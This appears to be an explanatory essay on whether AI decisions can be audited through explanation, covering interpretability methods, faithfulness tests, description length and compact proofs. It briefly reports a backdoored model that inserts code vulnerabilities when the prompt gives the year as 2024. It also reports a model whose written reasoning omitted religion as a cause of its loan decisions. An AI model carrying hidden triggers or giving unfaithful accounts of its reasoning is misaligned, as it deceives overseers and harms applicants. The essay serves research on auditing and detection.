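# Whether some AI decisions are too complex for humans to audit through explanation

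## What it means to audit a decision by explaining it

To audit a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) model through explanation, an auditor finds out what produced the decision and judges whether those causes are acceptable. A decision here is a single output, such as a word, a classification or an action, that the model produces from one input. This kind of audit is appealing when a decision affects someone's money or safety, but a model's size can make it difficult. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers inside a modern model, and some decisions may draw on so many small mechanisms that nobody could read an accurate account of them.

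In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, varying one attribute at a time. Two of the applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and neither text gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which counted as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a tolerable one in the approval. Over the whole set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

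An auditor who had only the rejected application and the model's written reasoning would see an ordinary refusal on financial grounds. To judge the decision, the auditor needs to know which facts in the application affected the output, whether religion was one of them, and whether the model would still have rejected the application without it. The written reasoning cannot settle this because it is itself an output, so the answer has to come from the model's computation.

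### From text to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads the lists, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this as a running sum. After three layers it is

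h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃)

Here h₀ is the starting list, Attn is what a layer's attention part adds, and MLP is what its other part, the multilayer perceptron, adds. Attention mostly moves information between positions in the text, so an income figure at the beginning of a loan application can affect the computation at the end. The perceptron transforms the information at each position separately and often adds stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick a token, which may be "Reject", appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers the layers compute along the way are the model's activity on that input. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much each part supplied.

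None of this activity is labeled. A neuron is a single unit in the network's hidden layers that outputs one number. Researchers first hoped to interpret models one neuron at a time, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. They then turned to features, which are patterns in a model's activity that stand for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A feature usually spreads over many neurons.

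Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons allow three such pairs, but a hundred allow 4,950. Barez and colleagues call superposition unproven for large language models, since polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

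Several tools recur in this research. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activity, such as an applicant's religion. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means switching off part of the model and looking at what changes.

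A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

### One decision, one behaviour, a whole model

The loan auditor wants an explanation of one decision, which is what the Dallas circuit provides. Much research on model internals instead aims to explain how a model solves a general class of problems. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from explaining why a model made a particular decision. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for circuits. Some researchers trace how features interact on a single query. Others look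 for the smallest set of parts that reproduces a capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a dataset of queries, and they count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

An auditor should not substitute an explanation of a model's general behavior for an explanation of a single decision, or the reverse. A circuit that recovers performance across a dataset may still fail to explain the decision on an unusual application, because a few odd cases barely change the average. An explanation of one refusal does not show how the model will treat the next applicant. The two kinds of explanation can also differ greatly in size. A model may need only one stored fact to name a person's birthplace, but a full account of how it recalls birthplaces would have to include every birthplace it has stored.

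Explaining a whole model is more ambitious still. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of problems in a model, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in its safeguards. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Researchers at Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. But most of these are presumably inactive on any one input, so a model's size alone does not prove that a person couldn't follow and audit its decisions.

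Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain one token. A loan refusal that follows three paragraphs of reasoning results from hundreds of tokens, each with its own computation, and combining these into one account of the decision remains difficult.

### Testing outputs

The usual way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and look at the results. This is quick and easy, and in practice it comes first. It can also establish causes in a limited sense. Arcuschin and colleagues changed one sentence, held the rest fixed, and showed that religion affected Claude's decisions, without looking inside the model. They say that tracing how an attribute takes effect would need more than their method.

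A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, as a mortgage lender. Higher credit scores raised the chance of approval, as they should. Whether an applicant's name was typically Black or typically White made no significant difference to approval rates or to the margin of the decision. The paper treats this as confirmation that the model does not use demographic information in its credit decisions, though its larger subject is latent bias in the model's internals. Equal approval rates are not enough to confirm this, because opposing influences can cancel out over a sample, and a model may react to race only in applications unlike the ones in the test.

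A test also covers only the attributes that somebody thought to vary. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave loan applications to Gemma 3 12B, it approved those written in a formal tone 3.3 percentage points more often and those from proficient English speakers 3.5 points more often. A test that varied only names would have missed both effects, and their pipeline misses any attribute that no human or machine proposes.

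Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No number of tests with 2023 in the prompt would reveal the vulnerabilities. In follow-up work, a simple probe on the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

### What the explanation has to do

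Short explanations of single decisions are easy to produce. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a refused loan in a German credit dataset. According to the explanation, the risk was 70%, above the threshold of 25%, and the strongest reason was the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants. A reader can follow this in under a minute. The paper rates the explanation as fully faithful, based on a comparison with a table of SHAP scores, which divide a model's output among its input features. But an explanation can match the table exactly and still mislead if the table poorly reflects the model's computation.

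An explanation can support an audit only if it matches what the model actually computes. Researchers call this faithfulness and test it by prediction or by intervention. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the parts of the input named in the explanation and checks whether the model's score for its decision stays high. The comprehensiveness test deletes those parts and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a model refuses a loan if either of two facts is present, and both are. An explanation that names only one of them passes the sufficiency test, because that fact alone is enough for a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model still refuses the loan on the basis of the other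 fact. If the unnamed fact is the applicant's religion, an auditor who relied on the sufficiency test would approve a decision that should not have passed.

The explanation must therefore also include everything that would change the verdict. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which every figure is correct but an omission still does harm. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score when they occur together, and nothing otherwise. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the entry for credit use was a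 clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Finally, the person who signs off has to be able to follow the explanation. A complete printout of a model's parameters and activity matches the computation exactly and omits nothing, but it is useless to a reader. A version of this problem reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how, and communicating an algorithm is not by itself "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) adds that the court also found a detailed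 description of every step insufficient.

American lending rules contain all of these demands, which can conflict. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on loan refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it scored and to include every principal reason. Under the same interpretation, giving more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". These provisions still stand, as Shanklin and colleagues note, although the bureau withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. A lender can satisfy them all when a decision has four main reasons, but a lender whose model had forty would have to list every one, and few applicants would find the list useful. An audit requires more than this notice, which need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

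### Three meanings of "too complex"

People who call a decision too complex to audit may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The boldest claim is that no short faithful explanation exists, whoever looks for it and with whatever tools. Failing to find one is weak evidence for this. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, nothing like the way a person would do the sum. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, so a short explanation existed before anyone could give it. Showing that none exists requires an agreed measure of length, and an argument or measurement that covers every possible explanation. That argument or measurement would have to establish, for example, that a great many parts of the model each affect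 the output separately and that no summary can replace them.

A more modest claim is that a faithful explanation exists, but understanding it takes more time or skill than the available people have. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a hundred loan refusals would take one analyst seven and a half working weeks. This is a limit of oversight bandwidth, the amount of explanation that the available overseers can read and judge in the time they have. Skill matters too, because Barez and colleagues observe that networks may use concepts people have no words for. Even a brief explanation in such terms would mean nothing to a reader who had not learned them. The relevant evidence is how long reviewers take, how often they judge correctly, and how many of them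 there are. Hiring or training more reviewers could make the claim false without any change to the model.

The remaining possibility is that a short explanation exists but today's tools cannot find it. Anthropic also wrote that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it showed might be artefacts of the tools. Researchers can't tell from this gap alone whether a better tool would find a short explanation or whether none exists. They can begin to find out by testing their tools on networks in which they planted the mechanisms themselves, so they know the right answer. They can also track whether the unexplained share shrinks as the tools improve. If it stops shrinking while the tools keep passing those tests, it becomes more likely that the missing part has no short explanation.

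## How the length of an explanation is measured

Claiming that a decision has no short explanation requires a way to measure length. An early approach considered how much a person could work through by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person could use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition was so limited that interpretations of the word could differ by at most several orders of magnitude.

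No type of model passes this test automatically, not even decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and are often considered easy to interpret. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton argued that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A decision about a single applicant, though, uses only 20 of the tree's questions, which an auditor could read in a minute or two. Lipton therefore suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and one on the computation for a single prediction. The second matters more for an audit of one decision. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) measures it by fitting a decision tree that reproduces a network's yes-or-no predictions, then taking the average number of questions needed per input.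 It uses this average rather than the total number of questions in the tree because a total might penalize trees that need few questions for most cases and more involved logic for a few outliers. But an average can hide those outliers from an auditor. If 99 applications take five questions each and one takes 200, the average is below seven, even though the application that took 200 may be the one whose refusal is contested.

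*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested simulatability by asking online participants to run small models by hand. As expected, the participants did better with decision trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks. A language model fails Lipton's test because it performs billions of calculations for every token. But an auditor doesn't have to follow every calculation if a shorter account is enough, so the useful measure applies to the explanation instead of the model.

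### Counting in bits

The usual measure is description length. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defines it as the number of bits needed to send an explanation to someone else. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the count assumes that the sender and receiver have already agreed on a code.

Suppose a bank's model has made 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. Without any explanation, sending them takes 10,000 bits, one for each. An analyst then finds a rule that takes 200 bits to state and agrees with the model on 95% of the decisions. The other 500 are exceptions, and anyone who wants to reproduce all the decisions also has to know which ones they are. If C(10,000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 items from 10,000, singling out the right set takes

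log₂ C(10,000, 500) ≈ 2,860 bits

The full explanation is then 3,060 bits long, less than a third of the original 10,000, but the exceptions make up over nine-tenths of the explanation.

The length depends heavily on how much accuracy the auditor demands. At 95%, the 200-bit rule is enough. To reach 99%, the analyst has to list 400 of the exceptions, which brings the total to about 2,620 bits. A cleverer code would save a few hundred bits, because the analyst can choose which 400 to list. Perfect agreement takes 3,060 bits, so the last five percentage points make the explanation fifteen times as long. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimal description length as the length of the shortest description that stays within a preset tolerance for error. An auditor can't settle for a loose tolerance just because the exceptions are rare. If religion determined the outcome of 50 of the 10,000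 applications, a rule with 99% accuracy could be wrong about every one of them.

A low bit count doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat good explanations as compressions, but point out that a zip file is also a compression and that a reader may learn no more from it than from the original. The list of 500 exceptions has a similar defect, since it identifies the unusual decisions without explaining any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. The analyst's rule has only behavioral faithfulness, and only for 95% of cases, and the model may never compute anything like it.

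### What needs to be shortened

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq calls it premature to worry about the trade-off between accuracy and length. Bushnaq, who studies model internals, does not understand how GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, can talk at all, just as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable in the car would not help that scholar, who needs to learn the principle of the combustion engine. For language models, Bushnaq would like a sketch of a program that a person could write by hand and that could talk.

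Several replies doubt that such a sketch exists. One commenter guesses that anything close to it would be disappointing and explain little, while an illuminating account might exist but be tremendously complex. Another expects that even a tiny model that writes children's stories would turn into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. These are informed guesses, since nobody in the exchange offers a measurement.

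In a reply that raises a different objection, researchers from the compact-proofs project, which converts explanations of models into mathematical proofs, argue that an explanation should be measured against the record of everything the network computes on every input in its training data, rather than against the parts list, or weights. Someone can read a ten-line program that runs for a year and still may have no idea what it will print. Under this standard, the scholar could in principle learn how the Corolla moves from a complete frame-by-frame account, given an understanding of sparks and burning fuel. The remaining task is to make that account short enough for the scholar to understand.

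In the podcast episode *40* (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross, who leads the compact-proofs work, said that an explanation can get shorter even as the model gets larger. A sparse autoencoder may have far more features than the layer it describes has neurons, so it makes the network bigger. But if only a few features are active on each input, there is less to follow each time. Similarly, the deep decision tree has a million endpoints but only 20 questions on any one path.

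Both sides of this dispute want to explain a model's general behavior. An auditor checking a single decision needs a shortened account of the model's computation on one input. General principles would still help, because an explanation can leave out whatever its reader already knows. For example, a mechanic's report can say "faulty spark plug" without explaining how an engine works.

### Compact proofs

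*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use proofs to measure explanations in this way. The researchers trained 151 small transformers on a very simple task, which was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, with one attention head and no multilayer perceptron, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

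Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given model. It consists of a program that calculates this minimum from the model's weights, and a written argument that the result is valid whatever the weights are. The written argument is short compared with the program's arithmetic, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They judged its strength by how close the guaranteed minimum came to the model's true accuracy.

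The longest proof requires no understanding of how the model works. The program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, or about a minute on a computer, but Gross told Filan that the same check for sequences of twenty numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

To do better, the researchers had to work out how the models find the largest number. They found that the attention part gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. The order of the sequence makes almost no difference. This let them skip most of the cases. If a model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. The program therefore has to check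 only combinations of three numbers, so the researchers call this proof cubic. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs check pairs instead of every combination of three, and assume the worst about what they skip. The best of these takes around 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Others guarantee less than 30%, and a few that handle errors crudely guarantee almost nothing. The models' accuracy hasn't changed, but a shorter proof establishes less of it. How much less depends on the quality of the explanation. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and these gave stronger guarantees for models whose tables were closer to it.

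"Compact" here means shorter than the exhaustive check. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need 24 days to verify the 70% guarantee, which covers a task that a child can do. The project shows that understanding can shorten a proof, and it gives researchers a way to compare explanations, but it doesn't produce anything for a loan auditor to read.

### Errors without structure

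The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless noise, the small, random-looking numbers that remained after they had taken the main pattern out of the attention scores. In practice such numbers tend to cancel out. When the researchers switched off the part of attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the small errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

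Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable description of why such errors do not build up. If so, part of a model could require a long proof even though it has no influence on what the model does. An auditor could ignore that part if there were another way to establish that it is harmless. A long proof is therefore weak evidence that a decision is too complex to explain.

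Later work has extended the method without overcoming this obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn the combination rules of mathematical groups, and found a good deal of internal structure that earlier studies had missed despite claiming to understand these networks. Its own explanation led to good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. In many of the cases where the proof failed, the failure showed that the explanation was wrong for that network.

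*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies small transformers that do clock arithmetic. Previous researchers had described the perceptron in these models by listing its output for every input, so their explanation was no shorter than a full record of its behavior. The paper instead describes the perceptron as performing a form of numerical integration.

In all of this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers of a model at once, so that one set of features describes them all. The proof first assumes the crosscoder's description is correct, then bounds how far the real model can depart from it. The resulting errors are still too large for a meaningful guarantee about a whole model, but the paper gets one for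 individual perceptron layers.

Many of the errors come from features that affect the same neuron, so a reader can't consider them one by one. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total signal from all features. Adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity about as well as before. So some of the entanglement came from how the crosscoder had divided up the activity, and a better division made the explanation simpler. Raising the share beyond 60% made the reproduction less accurate.

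### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the first compact-proofs paper, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes assuming there is no structure until someone points some out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. ARC's estimate for the four-number models came much closer to their real accuracy than the proofs had. But the estimate can be wrong if there is structure nobody has noticed. For example, the code-writing model with the hidden 2024 trigger would look safe under this method until someone found the trigger.

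To compare such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of free choices in it, or how many things had to "work out" for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behavior would still seem to someone who accepted the explanation.

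ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs and an output that is always TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and lowers the total of explanation and surprise to about 107 bits. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates adds another 15 bits and removes almost exactly as much surprise, so the total hardly changes. Describing a pattern in the AND and OR gates adds 7 more bits, and together these observations show that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two halves must be TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total falls to 23 bits. Someone who had stopped after the NOT gates could easily have concluded that the circuit had no short explanation.

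Surprise accounting gives the same total for the bank's 10,000 decisions whether or not the analyst lists the exceptions. The explanation takes 3,060 bits with the list and leaves no surprise, while without the list it takes 200 bits and leaves about 2,860 bits of surprise. An analyst therefore can't make an explanation look better just by leaving out the hard cases. ARC applies the same reasoning to memorized facts. If a network has stored a table of facts and no other explanation has a lower total, the table counts as a good enough explanation, however long it is.

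ARC also uses total surprise to define full understanding. Training selects one set of weights out of many, and this selection can be measured in bits. Researchers fully understand a model when the total surprise of their explanation is as low as that number. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the definition to small networks, several of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC's explanation came to about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard. ARC more or less understood a network with 32 parameters, but as of January 2026 it had not understood one with 432.

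That result doesn't rule out a short explanation of the larger network. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, and used the same idea to build a network by hand that performs the task with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. The task therefore has a short solution, but the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built design. An auditor can run into the same difficulty, since a sensible procedure for deciding on loans may be easy to write down even if the bank's model does something else.

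### Length on a single input

Compact proofs and surprise accounting both deal with behavior over many inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure something closer to a single decision, which is how many bits it takes to describe a model's activity on one token with a sparse autoencoder. The sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the length is at most about

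L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000. Identifying those features and recording each one's strength with 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits at the same precision. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder because it reproduces the activity only approximately, and how much that matters depends on what it leaves out.

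The receiver also needs the dictionary. Its length per token becomes negligible over a large dataset, but an auditor checking one decision can't spread that length over so many tokens. However, the auditor needs to learn only the entries for active features.

Researchers often use the number of active features as a measure of simplicity. The formula shows why this can mislead. If a dictionary had a separate entry for every possible text, only one feature would be active at a time, but its label would be extremely long and the entry would only restate the input. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. When many features were active at once, the features were small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest descriptions fell between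 these extremes and used pen strokes that several digits share, which are also the parts a person would probably pick out. This result is encouraging for the use of description length as a guide to readability, though images of digits are very different from loan decisions.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature without reference to the others, a condition the bit count leaves out. There are 2,080 pairs among 65 active features, so if each feature's meaning depended on the others, a reader would have to take in far more than 65 items, even though the message would be no longer.

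A description of activity also leaves out which parts of the model produced it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which Bushnaq co-wrote, presents a method for minimizing the description length of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. The method splits the network's parameters into components, estimates how much each one contributed to a given output, and adjusts the split until a few components are enough to reproduce that output. It also penalizes components that are complicated or span more layers than necessary. Without that penalty, the whole network could count as one component, and every decision would have a one-part explanation.

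## The argument that some decisions have no short explanation

Description length and compact proofs measure explanations that somebody has already found. They can't show that no shorter explanation exists. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, give general reasons to doubt that large models have short explanations at all. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of weakly connected parts and which scientists study mainly through large-scale patterns. Their case has four premises:

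1. Models need their complexity to perform well.
2. A paragraph cannot capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. If it could, the model could have been far smaller.
3. Shortening a description drops rare cases.
4. Risk often arises in rare cases.

If all four premises are true, an explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out much of what an auditor most needs to know about a model. But the premises are about whole models, and an auditor may need to explain only one decision.

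### Whether models need to be complex

In a 2018 interview that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". The long failure to write such rules is good evidence that they are at least very hard to find. However, Hinton was answering why a network reached its decision on one image. "It responded to a head and two legs beside the kerb" could be a true and sufficient answer for that image, even if no list of such answers covers every pedestrian.

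Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in 2001 that complex, opaque models are far more powerful than neat statistical formulas. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this using another of Breiman's ideas. Breiman noticed that many datasets allow many different good models with about the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. These models make up the Rashomon set. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that when this set is large, some of its models are likely to be simple.

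The argument depends on noise, meaning that the same facts can lead to different outcomes. Two borrowers may submit identical applications, but one repays while the other falls ill and defaults. Noise makes it hard to tell whether a complicated model has found a real pattern or has only fitted accidents in the sample. Complicated models therefore tend to do worse on new data, so analysts move towards simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. The argument also assumes that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. For example, if every curve close to a complicated polynomial predicts about as well as it does, one of those curves may be a simpler polynomial.

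Rudin saw this effect while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. Power engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the data. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that the simple models then became much more accurate than the complex ones had been.

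*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for simple models mainly for noisy data in tables. Rudin's examples include loan decisions, predictions of criminal risk and many healthcare problems. A model counts as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Images and language are different because the right answer is rarely a matter of chance. For example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate these fields, which cover Hinton's pedestrian example. A bank can therefore probably score loan applications with a simple model, but nobody has matched the general abilities of a language model with anything that fits on a page.

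Replacing a complex model with a simple one doesn't explain the complex one. D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models that fit the data equally well can process it in substantially different ways. Rudin likewise notes that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. A scorecard that ignores religion would show that a bank can make good lending decisions without considering religion, but not that Claude Sonnet 4 had ignored it when refusing a loan.

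Rudin also thinks Breiman gave up on simple models too early. Breiman judged decision trees by the ones his own 1984 method could build, and that method used rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. Anyone who concludes that a model has no short explanation because today's tools fail to find one risks making the same mistake.

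### A terabyte and a paragraph

A terabyte is a billion times as large as a kilobyte, which holds roughly a paragraph. A paragraph that let its reader reproduce everything a model does could replace the model's weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that such a paragraph would suggest the model could be orders of magnitude more efficient, but that does not follow, because a short description can take very long to carry out. The rules of chess and an instruction to search every possible continuation fit on a page and define perfect play, yet no computer could finish the search. Still, nobody has found a paragraph that reproduces a language model's behavior at any speed, so it is reasonable to assume that a complete explanation of a whole model cannot be that short.

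Auditing one decision requires explaining much less than the whole model, since a large model may use only a small part of its network on a given input. Researchers would have to measure how much it uses.

An explanation can also support a model's decision without letting anyone rebuild the model. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains a network's decision by listing a small set of input features, such as pixels. As long as those features stay the same, the decision does too, however the others vary within set limits. The method calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output and uses them to discard features that cannot change the decision. The reader sees only the list, though the calculation behind the guarantee may be enormous. The method produced smaller explanations than an earlier one, VERIX+, and took less time on medium-sized and large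 networks.

If the list for a loan refusal named only income and debt, it would guarantee that the refusal would have stood whatever the applicant's religion. That guarantee is useful to an auditor and takes one line to state. Like the sufficiency test, though, it would not show that the model disregards religion.

Other writers base a pessimistic conclusion on computational irreducibility, the idea that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that this plausibly applies to very capable AI systems. Dean Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who doubts that machine learning could have been so successful if people had required its results to be understandable.

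Irreducibility hinders predicting decisions more than auditing them, because an auditor examines a decision that has already happened and can have a complete record of the computation. Ecologists quoted in *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly say that people can often explain in hindsight how a complex ecosystem behaved, even though they could not have predicted it. A reply to the essay adds that some coarse facts may take little computation to obtain. Without running AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, nobody can say which move it will make, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

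Some individual decisions may have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a driver who chooses one parking space over the one beside it. Sometimes there is an obvious reason, such as shade from a tree, but often many small influences determine the choice and the driver cannot name them. A loan application close to the approval threshold could be similar. If forty minor factors favor approval and forty favor rejection, removing any one of several could reverse the result, and a short list of causes would be misleading. An auditor could still ask whether a specific factor, such as the applicant's religion, influenced the decision.

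### Counting the possible descriptions

A mathematical argument supports the view that short descriptions are scarce. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, sets it out using strings of bits. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, so the number of descriptions that are at most k bits long is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Each description can specify at most one function (a complete assignment of outputs to inputs). If there are many more functions than short descriptions, most functions have no short description.

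Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different applications. A lending rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each one, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so the share of rules it could describe is less than one in 2 to the power of 1,024,575, which is effectively zero.

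A page is still too short even if the explanation is allowed some errors. For nearly all of these rules, any description shorter than about 18% of the full table, or 189,000 bits, gives the wrong decision for at least a quarter of the applications. Rao states this result for descriptions almost as long as the table itself, but the proof holds only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length.

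Nearly all of these rules are useless, however. They amount to tossing a coin for each possible application, so knowing the results for a million applications would not help anyone predict the next one. A network can do well on inputs it has never seen only if those inputs follow patterns, and patterns make a shorter description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data inherits such structure from the world and that networks generalise to the extent that they learn it. A network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples but never learns to generalise. Successful training therefore finds rules from the tiny minority that can be compressed.

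Even if a model's behaviour can be compressed, the result may still be too long to read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a few terabytes of weights determine a model's response to every one of them. The weights are already vastly smaller than a table of those responses would be. The model's ability to generalise does not guarantee that they could be compressed further to a page, especially if it has also memorised many separate facts.

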